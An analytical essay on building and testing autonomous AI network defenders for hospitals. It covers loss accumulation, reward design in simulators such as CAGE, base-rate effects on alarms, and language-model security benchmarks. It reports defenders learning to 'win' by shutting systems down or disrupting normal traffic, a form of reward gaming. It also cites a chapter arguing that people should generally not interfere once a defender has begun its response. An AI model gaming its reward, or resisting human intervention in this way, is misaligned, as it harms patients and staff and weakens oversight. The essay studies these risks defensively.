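Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospital groups, and each has a 1% chance a year of a faulty mass isolation that costs 1 million dollars. If the faults are independent, the insurer pays about 10 million dollars a year and will almost never have to pay 50 million. If all the groups run the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the average is still 10 million a year, but it comes from a 1% chance each year of a 1-billion-dollar loss.

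Past claims help the insurer estimate the rate only if failures are independent, in which case it would have about 100 claims after ten years. With a fully shared fault, there would be a 90% chance of no claims in that time, and the insurer's records would then look the same as those of a perfectly safe product.

Real customers fall in between, because their settings and update times differ. The share of losses that comes from common suppliers also changes quickly. According to Cybersecurity Dive, vendor breaches caused 34% of losses at the insurer Resilience in the first half of 2025 and 2.3% a year later. Insurers call the build-up of losses from one cause "accumulation". The reinsurer Swiss Re considers extreme cyber accumulation too large for the private sector to carry, according to Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*.

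### How insurers have responded

An insurer has to estimate the probability of a loss to price cover for it, but can exclude the loss without an estimate, according to the reinsurer Gen Re. Gen Re gives the example of Lloyd's of London, which requires stand-alone cyber policies to exclude losses from state-backed attacks.

In January 2026, the insurance-data company Verisk introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. Big I, an association of insurance agents, quotes the definition of generative AI in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*: a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". A defender built on a language model would probably meet this definition. A classifier that only scores alarms might not, although a lawyer could argue that isolating a machine is a "response".

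These are standard forms that insurers can choose to adopt, so their existence doesn't show how many customers have lost cover. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that by July 2026 more insurers were filing to use AI exclusions, but nobody yet knew how widely they would apply them. The law firm Fenwick says insurance policies increasingly address AI explicitly, sometimes to cover it but more often to exclude it.

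The hospital's existing policies may still provide some protection. Another law firm, Jones Day (2026), argues that cyber or property insurance may cover business interruption involving AI. But a policy that pays only after an attack might not pay when the defender shuts down a ward because of a false alarm. The hospital should ask its insurer about that case in writing, and separately about injuries to patients, since different policies may apply.

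### Asking experts

When there are too few losses to fit a curve, someone has to estimate how large they could be, and some methods of doing this are much better than others. In structured expert judgement, an organiser asks each expert the same precise question. For the hospital, it might be, "If a faulty update isolated every workstation, how much would the group lose in the first week?" Each expert answers alone, giving a median and a range that should contain the true loss 90% of the time. The experts then explain their reasoning and may revise their answers.

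In the method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, the experts also answer test questions to which only the organiser knows the answers, such as the cost of past outages at other hospitals. The method gives more weight to experts whose ranges are reliable and narrow. An expert whose ranges contain the true answer on only 6 of 10 test questions is probably overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about one time in 80. The organiser can check the weights by setting them on half of the test questions and seeing whether the weighted answers are more accurate than a simple average on the other half.

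This check is weaker than it looks when the test questions are about ordinary outages, because an expert can estimate a 200,000-dollar loss well without being able to estimate a 200-million-dollar one. Agreement among the experts can also mislead if they have all read the same vendor's report.

The estimate also depends on how the organiser combines the experts' answers. If one expert expects a loss of 10 million dollars and another expects 1 billion, the ordinary average is 505 million and the geometric mean is 100 million. Publishing only one of these figures would hide the disagreement, so the organiser should also publish each expert's answer and reasons.

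### Working through a scenario

A scenario breaks the question of how large a loss could be into a series of smaller questions. *Triple threat* (2024), by the insurers Beazley and Munich Re and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, develops scenarios for malware that hits many insured companies at once. For the defender, an analyst might start with a faulty update that isolates every workstation at the customers that install it. The inputs below are invented.

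| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hospital groups with the defender | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Share that installs the update | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Hours without workstations | 6 | 24 | 72 |
| Loss per group per hour | $20,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Total loss | $7 million | $216 million | $1.9 billion |

The totals differ by a factor of 270, which is too wide a range for setting a premium. The table shows that the length of the outage is the first input to measure, because it varies by a factor of 12, more than any other, and the hospital can test it with a drill. If a technician needs ten minutes to reconnect a workstation by hand, ten technicians would need 83 hours to reconnect 5,000 workstations. That is longer than the analyst's worst case, so the top of the analyst's range would be too low.

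An analyst can also check the method by running it on an old incident, using only what people knew on the first day, and comparing the result with the final loss. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost 1.9 billion pounds (Hinton, 2026, *Half Of This Year's Manufacturing Ransomware*). Most of the affected organisations were small and medium-sized suppliers. A scenario that counted only the carmaker's lost production would have missed their losses, just as a hospital scenario might miss losses at clinics that depend on the hospital's laboratory. Because the 1.9 billion figure is itself an estimate, even a close match would be only moderate evidence that the method works.

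Scenarios cover only events that someone has thought of, and they don't show how likely those events are. Geneva Association (2023) cites a Lloyd's scenario in which an attack on a payment system costs the world economy 3.5 trillion dollars, and stresses how uncertain such losses are. Multiplying that figure by a guessed probability would give an expected loss no more reliable than the guess.

The hospital can still use a scenario to limit the damage in advance. If a separate control stops the defender from isolating more than 20 workstations an hour, and staff notice the fault within two hours, they will have at most 40 workstations to reconnect instead of 5,000. But a real attack could spread faster than the defender is allowed to respond, so a person on duty should be able to lift the limit immediately.

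## Training a defender when real examples are missing

A cap on isolations limits the damage from bad decisions, but the defender still has to learn to make good ones. Its basic decision is whether an alarm is strong enough to justify cutting off a machine. Let $p$ again be the probability of an attack, $C$ the cost of a needless isolation, and $L$ the loss that isolation prevents in a real attack, after subtracting the disruption it causes. Isolation is worthwhile when $pL>(1-p)C$, or

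$$p>\frac{C}{C+L}.$$

The earlier rule, $pL>C$, gives the same answer. It just doesn't subtract the disruption from $L$.

If $L$ is 2 million dollars, the threshold is 1% when $C$ is 20,000 and 9% when $C$ is 200,000. Suppose the true cost is 200,000, but the hospital has no records of how isolating machines affects its wards and trains its defender using 20,000. The defender will then isolate a machine when the probability of an attack is 5%, and each such isolation will on average cost 90,000 dollars more than it saves. More records of attacks wouldn't fix this, because they improve the estimate of $p$, not $C$.

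### Training a detector on few attacks

Scarce examples make it hard to train a detector as well as to estimate $p$. If ten sessions in a million are malicious, a detector that labels every session harmless is 99.999% accurate, so a program that only maximises accuracy can ignore attacks.

Reweighting makes each attack count for more during training. If a missed attack does 100 times as much harm as a needless isolation, the trainer can give attacks 100 times the weight of harmless sessions. A well-trained detector's score will then pass 50% when $p$ passes 1/101, which is the 1% threshold. Trainers often choose a weight that makes the two classes count equally overall, which at the hospital would be about 100,000. A score of 99% from that detector means a true probability of only 0.1%, because the odds of 99 to 1 must be divided by 100,000. A defender that treated the score as the true probability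 would isolate far too many machines. Reweighting also adds no information about attacks, and at that weight one harmless session mislabelled as an attack has as much influence as 100,000 correctly labelled harmless sessions.

Oversampling adds artificial attacks to the training data. The best-known method, SMOTE, takes a recorded attack $x_i$, picks one of the attacks most similar to it, $x_j$, and creates a new one on the line between them:

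$$x_{\text{new}}=x_i+\lambda(x_j-x_i),$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If one intruder copied 200 files in 2 minutes and another copied 600 in 10 minutes, the new record might show 400 files in 6 minutes. When attacks are few, even the most similar one may be quite different. A login at 3:00 that copied 10,000 files and a login at 15:00 that copied none would produce a login at 9:00 that copied 5,000, which may be how the records office starts its day.

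In *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems*, Alboushy, Jafar and colleagues (2026) used a version of SMOTE that also handles categorical data, such as event type. They trained their detector on web attacks staged against a test application. Its F1 score fell from 0.905 to 0.465 when new types of attack appeared. Retraining on only the newer data raised the score to 0.695. Retraining on both old and new data raised it to 0.814, though the detector then did slightly worse on the original types. SMOTE couldn't have prevented the fall, because every artificial attack it creates lies between attacks already in the training data.

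The program can also train without any examples of attacks. It learns what normal sessions look like, for example by compressing and reconstructing each one, and flags those it reconstructs badly. This can catch a new kind of attack. But the score measures how unusual a session is, while the hospital needs the probability that it is an attack. Suppose the program flags 10 harmless sessions a day. If half of the ten daily attacks are as unusual as those sessions, it also flags 5 attacks, and $p$ is 33%. If only one attack in 100 is that unusual, it flags one attack every ten days, and $p$ is about 1%. The first figure justifies isolation at either value of $C$, and the second only just reaches the lower threshold. The hospital would need labelled attacks to find out which figure is right.

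Generative models can produce more varied artificial attacks than SMOTE can. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator produces artificial records and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. But a generator trained on the 11 Heartbleed flows in CICIDS2017 has little to learn from, and the discriminator checks only whether a record looks real, not whether the attack would work. A team can avoid the second problem by having a language model write attack scripts, running them in a test network, and keeping the records of those that succeed. The number of records made this way doesn't show how often real intruders use the attack, so the base rate still has to come from real logs.

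### Learning by trial and error

With all of these methods, the program learns to recognise attacks and a formula then decides what to do. Reinforcement learning trains the decision itself. On each turn, the defender receives a description of the network's state, chooses an action, and gets a reward, which is a number that rates the result. Over many runs it learns to choose actions that maximise the total

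$$G=r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2r_3+\dots,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward on turn $t$ and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma=0.99$, a penalty 100 turns from now counts for 37% of its face value.

Training a defender by trial and error takes thousands to millions of runs, according to *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024). No hospital could let software learn by isolating its wards at random, so researchers use simulators. The best-known is CybORG, on which research agencies from five countries have based a series of competitions called the CAGE challenges. In the second challenge, CAGE 2, the network has 13 machines. The defender sees four bits of information about each machine and chooses among 145 combinations of action and target, such as removing malware from a machine, planting a decoy on it, or restoring it from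 a clean copy. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) points out that human defenders have a wider choice of actions.

The defender in CAGE 2 can only lose points. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) lists the penalties per turn as 0.1 for an intruder on a user's machine, 1 for an intruder on a server, 10 if the intruder disrupts the main operational server, and 1 for restoring a machine. Under these penalties, restoring a user's machine is worthwhile only if it prevents more than ten turns of intrusion there or stops the intruder from reaching a server.

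Training a defender in a simulator still requires real data, because estimating how often it would detect each attacker action takes labelled attacks. By default, the CAGE 2 defender sees everything the attacker does. Oesch and colleagues instead gave the actions detection rates they considered realistic, such as 50% for a new user account and 5% for a new session. They found that these rates affected how well the defender performed, and warn that one trained with the wrong rates may fail on a real network.

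The simulator also needs simulated ordinary users. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 25 specialists, warns that without them a defender may learn to stop attacks by severely disrupting normal traffic. CSET gives the extreme case of an agent that keeps malware off every system by switching them all off. Even with simulated users, harm that appears after the last turn isn't counted. For example, a defender trained in runs of 100 turns can't learn from a firewall exception that an intruder exploits five months later.

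### Who sets the price of disruption

In reinforcement learning, penalties for defensive actions replace $C$. Hicks and colleagues write that specialists typically choose these penalties by judgement. In Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator, the penalty for isolating a machine is ten times the penalty for restoring one. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) describes Yawning Titan's penalty values as arbitrary and reports finding no clear justification for them.

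The fourth CAGE challenge deducts one point for every command to restore a machine, but the reward tables in its documentation don't list this penalty. Rice, Park and Kwasinski found in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) that this penalty made up 41.4% of the points lost by one of the two leading defenders. Anyone who relied on the documentation would badly misunderstand what that defender had learned to avoid.

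Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) had a better basis for the penalties in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. An outside party that had also designed the network's functions rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for availability, integrity and confidentiality. The penalty for shutting a machine down is its availability rating, applied on every turn. Blocking its traffic carries half that penalty, a ratio the researchers assumed themselves.

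| Training environment | Price of defensive actions | Price of a successful attack | Who chose the prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yawning Titan | 10 per isolation, 1 per restored machine | 1 per compromised machine, once more than 30% are compromised | Its developers |
| CAGE 2 | 1 per restored machine | 0.1 to 10 per turn | The challenge's designers |
| CAGE 4 | 1 per restore command, plus users' lost work | Users' lost work and the attacker's completed disruptions | The challenge's designers |
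| Nyberg and colleagues | 2 to 5 per turn for a shutdown, half that for blocking | 4 to 9 per turn for each compromised machine | An outside party and the researchers |

None of these penalties seems to be based on measurements of how past actions affected users. A five-point scale is also too coarse for a hospital. In the earlier example, the penalty for isolating an intensive-care computer was 40 times the penalty for isolating an office computer, but this scale can weight the most important machine at most five times as heavily as the least important one.

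A trainer could avoid the problem by leaving defensive actions out of the reward. Bates and colleagues tried this by giving defenders only one reward, a point for each turn on which the attacker was contained. In a faster version of CAGE 2, these defenders restored 66 machines per 100 turns, compared with 86 for defenders trained on the standard penalties, and they left fewer machines under the attacker's control on average. Bates and colleagues conclude that simple rewards can teach defenders to use disruptive actions sparingly without an explicit penalty.

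That conclusion depends on the simulator. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first on each turn, the same kind of reward produced defenders that restored a machine on all 100 turns, while defenders trained with penalties did so on 81. The simple reward had another drawback in CAGE 2, where the attacker disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per run instead of 0.03. A hospital that leaves out $C$ therefore can't be sure that its defender will avoid unnecessary disruption to the wards.

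A better use of limited data is to train several versions of the defender, with $C$ set to 20,000, 60,000 and 200,000 dollars, and run them on the same alarms. If all three make the same decision about office computers but different decisions about ward computers, the hospital can use its follow-up visits for the wards.

### Moving a trained defender to another network

A defender that does well in a simulator may do badly elsewhere because real machines, users and attackers behave differently, or because the simulator's turns and actions poorly match events on a network. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites an early test of CybORG in which defenders trained in simulation had a success rate of only 66% in a matching emulation, a network of virtual machines running real software.

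In a larger test, Nyberg and colleagues trained defenders on 2 million simulated steps and moved them to an emulated network of 37 machines with simulated office workers. Automated attack software had two hours to break in. In one setting it took the fastest route to the payroll server, and in the other it explored more widely. The defenders could shut machines down or block their traffic. The test had 134 runs across all conditions. The table gives the average cost when the office workers were active, with the part due to the defender's own actions in brackets.

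| Defender | Direct attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---:|---:|
| Does nothing | 2,883 (0) | 10,875 (0) |
| Fixed rule that acts on every alert | 9,525 (8,046) | 12,157 (10,107) |
| Trained on error-free alerts | 13,205 (11,770) | 14,270 (12,456) |
| Trained with 1% false and missed alerts | 5,812 (4,157) | 8,597 (5,565) |
| Human operators | 2,956 (815) | 2,875 (1,069) |

The defender trained on error-free alerts did more damage than the attacks it was meant to stop. With office workers present, about 3.3% of possible alerts were false on each turn, and the defender had not learned that alerts could be false. Adding errors to the training more than halved the damage against the direct attacker, but doing nothing still resulted in less damage.

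The ranking also depends on how heavily the scoring counts attack damage relative to isolations. Against the direct attacker, damage would have to count about 3.4 times as heavily for the better of the two trained defenders to match doing nothing. Against the exploring attacker, damage could count almost 30% less and the defender would still beat doing nothing. To judge from these results whether such a defender would help a hospital, one would need to know how harmful an isolation is there.

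Some of the problems had little to do with learning. In an early version, blocking a machine also cut it off from the monitoring server, so the defender could no longer see what was happening on that machine. The simulated workers switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down, as nurses might. For a while the attack software was faulty, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping the attacks. They noticed the mistake only when they compared those defenders with one that did nothing.

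Du and Kiekintveld trained their defender directly in an emulated network of eight machines instead of a simulator. The defender could isolate or restart a machine, collect more detailed logs, plant a decoy, or wait. To reduce the number of real trials, it learned a model of how the network responds and practiced mostly inside that model. After three days of training, it lost an average of 48 points per run against a cautious attacker and 38 against a bolder one. A defender following hand-written rules lost 138 and 88, and one trained with the better of two standard learning methods lost 102 and 76.

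Those three days could have included at most about 4,100 attacks, which is very few for reinforcement learning. At one serious intrusion every 20 years, the hospital would need 82,000 years to collect as many. The emulation ran real software, but its attackers followed two fixed scripts and its users were simulated. During training, the system also used labels for the attacker's next action and target, which a real intruder would not supply.

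Rice and colleagues know of no defender yet in production whose responses come from reinforcement learning. The automatic isolation that companies already use follows playbooks, fixed instructions triggered by particular signs of attack.

### Defenders built on language models

A language model has already learned about many kinds of attack from text, so it can defend a network without millions of practice runs. It can also read raw log entries, whereas many defenders trained by reinforcement learning need a fixed list of machines. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) tests such models in CAGE 4, where the defending team loses points when users can't work, even if its own restore or block action is the cause. By 2026, researchers were also using language models to propose defences for emulated networks, though fewer than half of the proposals in Frydman and colleagues'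 experiments worked.

This eases the shortage of attack examples but helps much less with $C$. A language model may have learned that intensive care matters more than the booking office, but it won't have the information that a ward's second computer is broken tonight unless somebody provides it or the model can read the maintenance records. Relying on existing knowledge also means relying on human assumptions. Hicks and colleagues value reinforcement learning because it can find strategies without those assumptions, which attackers often exploit.

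### Three proposals from 2023

The 2023 chapter on risk management that noted the lack of data on agents' harm also proposed ways to control a defender, including a second agent to monitor it. The second agent still lacks examples to learn from, because the labelled agent runs that researchers have collected since then show what looks dangerous but not how much harm follows.

Rice and colleagues have built a simpler supervisor for CAGE 4, which follows a script and therefore needs no labelled examples of harm. Their work revealed that a supervisor can do considerable harm just by intervening at the wrong moment, a risk the chapter didn't discuss. The simulator ignores any command that reaches a defender while it is busy with another, but still deducts points for a restore. When the supervisor waited until the defender was free, the score improved by about 25 points per run with one defender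 and 28 with the other. Without a supervisor, these defenders lost about 191 and 131 points.

The chapter also suggested a system modelled on a GAN. The defender would take the generator's place, and a discriminator would try to tell its actions from a collection of acceptable ones, which would push the defender towards acceptable behaviour. Someone would first have to collect and check those acceptable actions. Records of human defenders at work are an obvious source, and CSET suggests using them to begin an agent's training through imitation. But an action can resemble a good one and still be wrong, as when a defender mistakes an approved data migration for ransomware. The chapter presented the idea as a hypothesis, and it still seems to be one.

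The last proposal was to simulate the outcome of an action before taking it. This needs no labelled examples of harm, but it needs an accurate model of the network and everyone who depends on it. The chapter warns that a wrong forecast could make people overconfident in the chosen action. Parts of such a system exist, including Frydman and colleagues' replayed attacks and Du and Kiekintveld's learned model, although their defender uses the model only during training. Time is a serious obstacle, because a single run on Du and Kiekintveld's eight machines takes about eight minutes and some attackers now compromise several systems in less time. A faster simulation has to leave out detail, and developers have the least data about what happens on the wards.

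### Limits on harm and fixed rules

A hospital that can't put a price on delayed treatment can set a limit instead. In constrained reinforcement learning, the defender maximises its security reward $G$ subject to

$$E[H]\le d,$$

where $H$ is the harm it causes, such as the number of ward outages in a year, and $d$ is the most that the hospital will accept on average. During training, the program charges the defender a penalty $\lambda$ for each outage. It raises $\lambda$ while there are too many outages and lowers it when there are fewer than the limit allows. The program therefore finds a price by itself, and the managers only have to choose $d$.

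They still need data, because the simulator has to model which isolations cause outages. If it produces only half as many outages as the real wards would suffer, a defender that causes five a year in the simulator will cause ten in the wards. A limit on the average can also allow a rare disaster. A faulty response that causes 100 outages once every 20 years averages five a year, so it would meet a limit of five. To prevent this, the trainer can limit the average harm in the worst 5% of years, a measure called conditional value at risk, which would be 100 outages in this example. Bates and colleagues use this measure to compare defenders after training, and describe limiting it during training as a promising direction for cyber defence.

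Some costs are too uncertain or too serious to leave to learning. For these, the chapter recommends explicit rules that override what the defender has learned, though it notes that nobody can write a rule for every situation. The hospital might forbid the defender from isolating any computer that controls a drug pump. The trainer should apply the rule in the simulator too, or the defender may learn a strategy that depends on a forbidden action. An intruder who finds out which machines are exempt from isolation can hide on them, so these machines need other protection, such as a strict list of the machines they can communicate with.

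Rules are more useful for restraining a defender than for replacing it. Against both attackers in Nyberg and colleagues' test, the fixed rule acted on every alert and cost more than doing nothing. A rule based on the threshold can allow for uncertainty about $C$. If the hospital knows only that $C$ lies between 20,000 and 200,000 dollars, the defender can isolate machines when $p$ is above 9% and leave them connected when it is below 1%. Between those values, it can block a single connection or ask a person.

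### Whether people should step in during an attack

Asking a person has its own risks. The chapter argues that someone who takes over during an attack may not understand the situation well enough and may ruin a defence that was working. It compares this with a driver grabbing the wheel when a self-driving car has already begun to swerve around a child. The cyber case is worse in one respect, because a driver with enough time can usually drive the car, but nobody can match a defender that reads thousands of events a second. The chapter concludes that people should generally not interfere once a defender has begun a planned response, especially when time is short. Research funders have a similar aim. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes a programme run by Britain, the United States and Canada whose stated goal is fully autonomous defence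 with less need for human intervention.

The chapter acknowledges that the comparison with the car assumes the machine rarely makes mistakes. The data needed to show this for a cyber defender is missing. CSET also points out that people aren't always too slow, because copying large files takes time and even automated attackers may move slowly to avoid detection.

Nyberg and colleagues' results support CSET's view. The five human operators had only a standard monitoring screen and a simple web form, but their average cost was about half that of the better trained defender against the direct attacker and a third against the exploring one. They did better mainly because they ignored more false alerts. However, five people are a small sample, and the attack software needed about two hours to reach its goal. The operators might not have had time to respond to an attack that took two minutes.

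For fast attacks, the hospital can let the defender isolate a machine at once and have an analyst review the decision immediately afterwards. The analyst only has to check for things the defender can't see, such as planned maintenance or a patient who depends on the machine, and reconnect it if the isolation was a mistake. She could still be wrong and let an intruder back in, so the defender should keep watching the machine closely. Quick reversals also make needless isolations cheaper. If they cut $C$ from 200,000 dollars to 20,000, the threshold falls from 9% to 1%, and the defender can act on much weaker evidence.

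## Testing a defender when attacks are rare

To apply a threshold such as 1% or 9%, the hospital has to know how often an alarm is real, and most tests don't measure this directly. They measure the detection rate $d$, which is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the false-alarm rate $f$, which is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If $b$ is the base rate, the share of alarms that are real is

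$$\frac{bd}{bd+(1-b)f}.$$

With the hospital's 10 attacks in a million daily sessions, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and has a 0.1% false-alarm rate would raise about 10 real alarms and 1,000 false ones a day, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this calculation known among security researchers. His example was a small site with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms would be real. If it missed 30% of the intrusions, that share would fall only to 58%, so the false-alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. Axelsson thought that most people would find it unacceptable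 if even half of the alarms were false. He based this on studies of operators at places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security.

A defender that acts alone won't start ignoring alarms because many are false, but acting on false alarms disrupts other people's work. If it isolated a machine at every one of the 1,010 alarms, it would break even only if stopping an attack prevented about 100 times as much harm as a needless isolation caused. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* also finds it costly to act on every signal when attackers are rare, and proposes waiting-time policies instead. A test of such a policy has to include the damage attackers do during the wait.

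The hospital should measure the false-alarm rate and the detection rate on separate data, because harmless sessions are far more common than attacks. If the detector raises 10 false alarms on a quiet day with a million sessions, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate is about 5 to 18 per million. That interval describes only one day, and a software update the following week could produce hundreds of false alarms. To measure the detection rate, somebody has to stage attacks. The hospital can then put both rates into the formula, along with the base rate from its own logs.

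### Accuracy and its alternatives

Suppose a vendor tests the same detector on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless sessions, and it raises 990 real alarms and one false one. The vendor can truthfully advertise that 99.9% of the detector's alarms are real, even though only 1% of its alarms at the hospital are.

Both figures measure the detector's precision. Recall is another name for the detection rate, and accuracy is the share of all cases that the detector classifies correctly. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four possible results: $c$ attacks caught, $m$ attacks missed, $a$ false alarms and $h$ harmless cases left alone.

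$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ch-am}{\sqrt{(c+m)(h+a)(c+a)(h+m)}}$$

It is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for one that does no better than chance. A cost-weighted score is the number of misses times the cost of a miss, plus the number of false alarms times the cost of a false alarm. The next table compares three detectors over one day at the hospital. It assumes a missed attack costs $1,000 on average, since most intruders find nothing useful, and each false alarm causes a needless isolation costing $500.

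| | Silent | Sensitive | Cautious |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks caught, of 10 | 0 | 9.9 | 7 |
| False alarms | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 99.9990% | 99.90% | 99.9987% |
| Recall | 0% | 99% | 70% |
| Precision | undefined | 1% | 41% |
| MCC | 0 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Cost per day | $10,000 | $500,100 | $8,000 |

The detector that never raises an alarm has the highest accuracy. The sensitive detector has the highest recall but would cost the hospital half a million dollars a day. The cautious detector has the highest MCC and the lowest cost, though the cost result depends on the prices used. If a needless isolation costs more than 700 dollars, switching the cautious detector off is cheaper.

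In *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, Wang (2026) uses a cost-weighted score of this kind and assumes that misses are far worse than false alarms. That is reasonable when a false alarm takes ten minutes of an analyst's time, but it may be wrong when a false alarm leads the defender to disconnect a hospital ward.

MCC needs no prices, but it depends on the mix of cases in the test. The sensitive detector scores 0.99 on the vendor's evenly mixed test and 0.10 at the hospital. Recall and the false-alarm rate don't change merely because a tester adds more harmless cases, so these are the figures to ask a vendor for. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a paper that reports 99% recall without the false-alarm rate at the deployed base rate hasn't addressed the operator's question.

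When attacks are rare, a detector can miss all of them and still have high accuracy. *Evaluating MCC for Low-Frequency Cyberattack Detection in Imbalanced Intrusion Detection Data* (Thiyagarajan and Williams, 2025) reports tests of detectors on the 36 infiltration flows in CICIDS2017 and 20,000 harmless ones. Several detectors caught none of the 36 but had an accuracy of about 99.8%. Their Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) was 0. Another detector caught all 36 and had an MCC of 0.986, but its accuracy was less than 0.2 percentage points higher.

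In Wang's experiment on 100,000 flows from CICIDS2017, the best single detector had an accuracy of 99.5% and an average recall of 75% on the rare classes, which were bots, password guessing and web attacks. Wang also tried five ways of combining several detectors. Four of them matched the 99.5% accuracy, but their recall on rare classes was only 56% to 59%. One of these four caught just 4% of the bots, though the dataset's faulty bot labels may partly explain that figure. The fifth had the highest accuracy, 99.6%, but a rare-class recall of 68%, so choosing by accuracy would have meant rejecting the single detector, which was the best at detecting rare attacks.

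A defender may also need to know the type of attack, since password guessing and data theft call for different responses. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports balanced accuracy, the average recall across classes. On one dataset, balanced accuracy was 99.3% when the detector only had to separate attacks from normal traffic, and 38.2% when it also had to name the type of attack. Recall weighted by class size was still 80.5% when naming attack types, because the common classes made up most of that average.

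### Tests with only a few attacks

In a test, *ST-GAT* (2026), a detector that analyses traffic in short time windows, caught 33 of 36 infiltration windows and raised 11 false infiltration alarms, giving a recall of 92% and a precision of 75%. With ten times as many harmless windows of the same kind, it would have raised about 110 false alarms, and its precision would have fallen to 23%. Its recall would have stayed the same, but that estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 36 windows, and its 95% interval runs from 78% to 97%.

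A detector that catches all 11 Heartbleed flows in CICIDS2017 could still have a true miss rate of 24%, by the same reasoning that applies to a year of isolations without an injury.

| Attacks in the test, all caught | Highest miss rate that still fits |
|---:|---:|
| 2 | 78% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 36 | 8% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) tests on only two Heartbleed flows, because it divides the 11 in CICIDS2017 among training, tuning and testing. Thiyagarajan and Williams used cross-validation to test on all 11. They split the data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every flow once.

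Cross-validation can't make the attacks more varied, though. All 11 flows come from the same staged exercise, so they may provide little more evidence than a single attack would about an intruder who exploits the flaw with different software. A hospital that wants to support a claim that its miss rate is below 5% needs 59 different attacks rather than repeats of the same one.

### Tests of language-model defenders

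Since 2025, researchers have built several tests for language models in defensive work. Most score answers to questions, so they can't show whether a model would isolate the wrong machine.

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, contains 609 multiple-choice questions about malware and 588 about threat reports. For the malware questions, Deason and colleagues ran public samples in an isolated environment and gave the models the logs. A model had to select all the correct options and no others. Models available in 2025 answered 23% to 34% of the malware questions and 43% to 53% of the threat-report questions correctly, against less than 2% for random guessing. Deason and colleagues warn against using the scores to predict performance in production. They would like to add a test of incident response, but point out that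 experts may disagree about which threats an organisation should deal with first.

*ExCyTIn-Bench*, by Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025), tests models on eight known attacks, including a ransomware campaign, that the researchers re-enacted in the cloud systems of a fictional company. The model receives an alert and a question, and has to search for the answer by writing database queries across 57 tables of logs. On 589 test questions, with partial credit for intermediate findings, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.606 out of 1 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.582.

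All 589 questions concern the same eight attacks, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Claude Opus 4.5 did better on five attacks and GPT-5.1 on three, which isn't enough to tell which model investigates better. Every question starts from an alert that belongs to a real attack, so a model can't fail by raising a false alarm. In a smaller experiment, the older GPT-4o scored 0.46 when it could search only the alert tables and 0.21 when it could search only the raw logs. A model that investigates alerts well may therefore do badly against an intruder who doesn't trigger any.

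Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested newer models on BOTS v1, a public exercise with 31 scored questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack at a fictional company. They also asked the questions without giving the models any logs or tools.

| Model | Score with logs and tools | Score from the questions alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% |
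| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 14.6% |

If a model can give half of the answers to an investigation without seeing any evidence, the exercise was probably in its training data, since the logs and answers have been public since 2017. The 88.4% for Claude Fable 5 is therefore better evidence of investigative skill than the slightly higher score of Claude Opus 4.8.

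The scores were also unstable. When Kassianik and colleagues repeated the test after OpenAI had verified their account, all three versions of GPT-5.6 scored 12 to 14 points lower. They don't know whether the verification, the date or a change in OpenAI's systems caused the drop. If a hospital reaches a model over the internet, the model's performance may change even when its name doesn't, so the hospital should repeat a short test regularly.

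Two other benchmarks use more varied attacks. *SIR-Bench* (2026) has 794 cases, made by replaying 129 anonymised incident patterns in a controlled cloud. The scoring assumes that nothing malicious happened unless the model finds evidence beyond the alert, so a model can't earn credit by repeating the alert. In *SecRespond* (2026), 23 models worked on ten compromised networks. They reliably found the problems alerts had pointed to, but struggled to look for others and to repair all the damage.

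*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) counted the defender's needless actions. The defender is a language model that reads logs, alerts and emails, and can isolate a machine, block a domain or reset an account. Another language model plays the attacker, moving through fixed stages from a phishing email to data theft. Four defenders each played 40 episodes of up to 15 steps.

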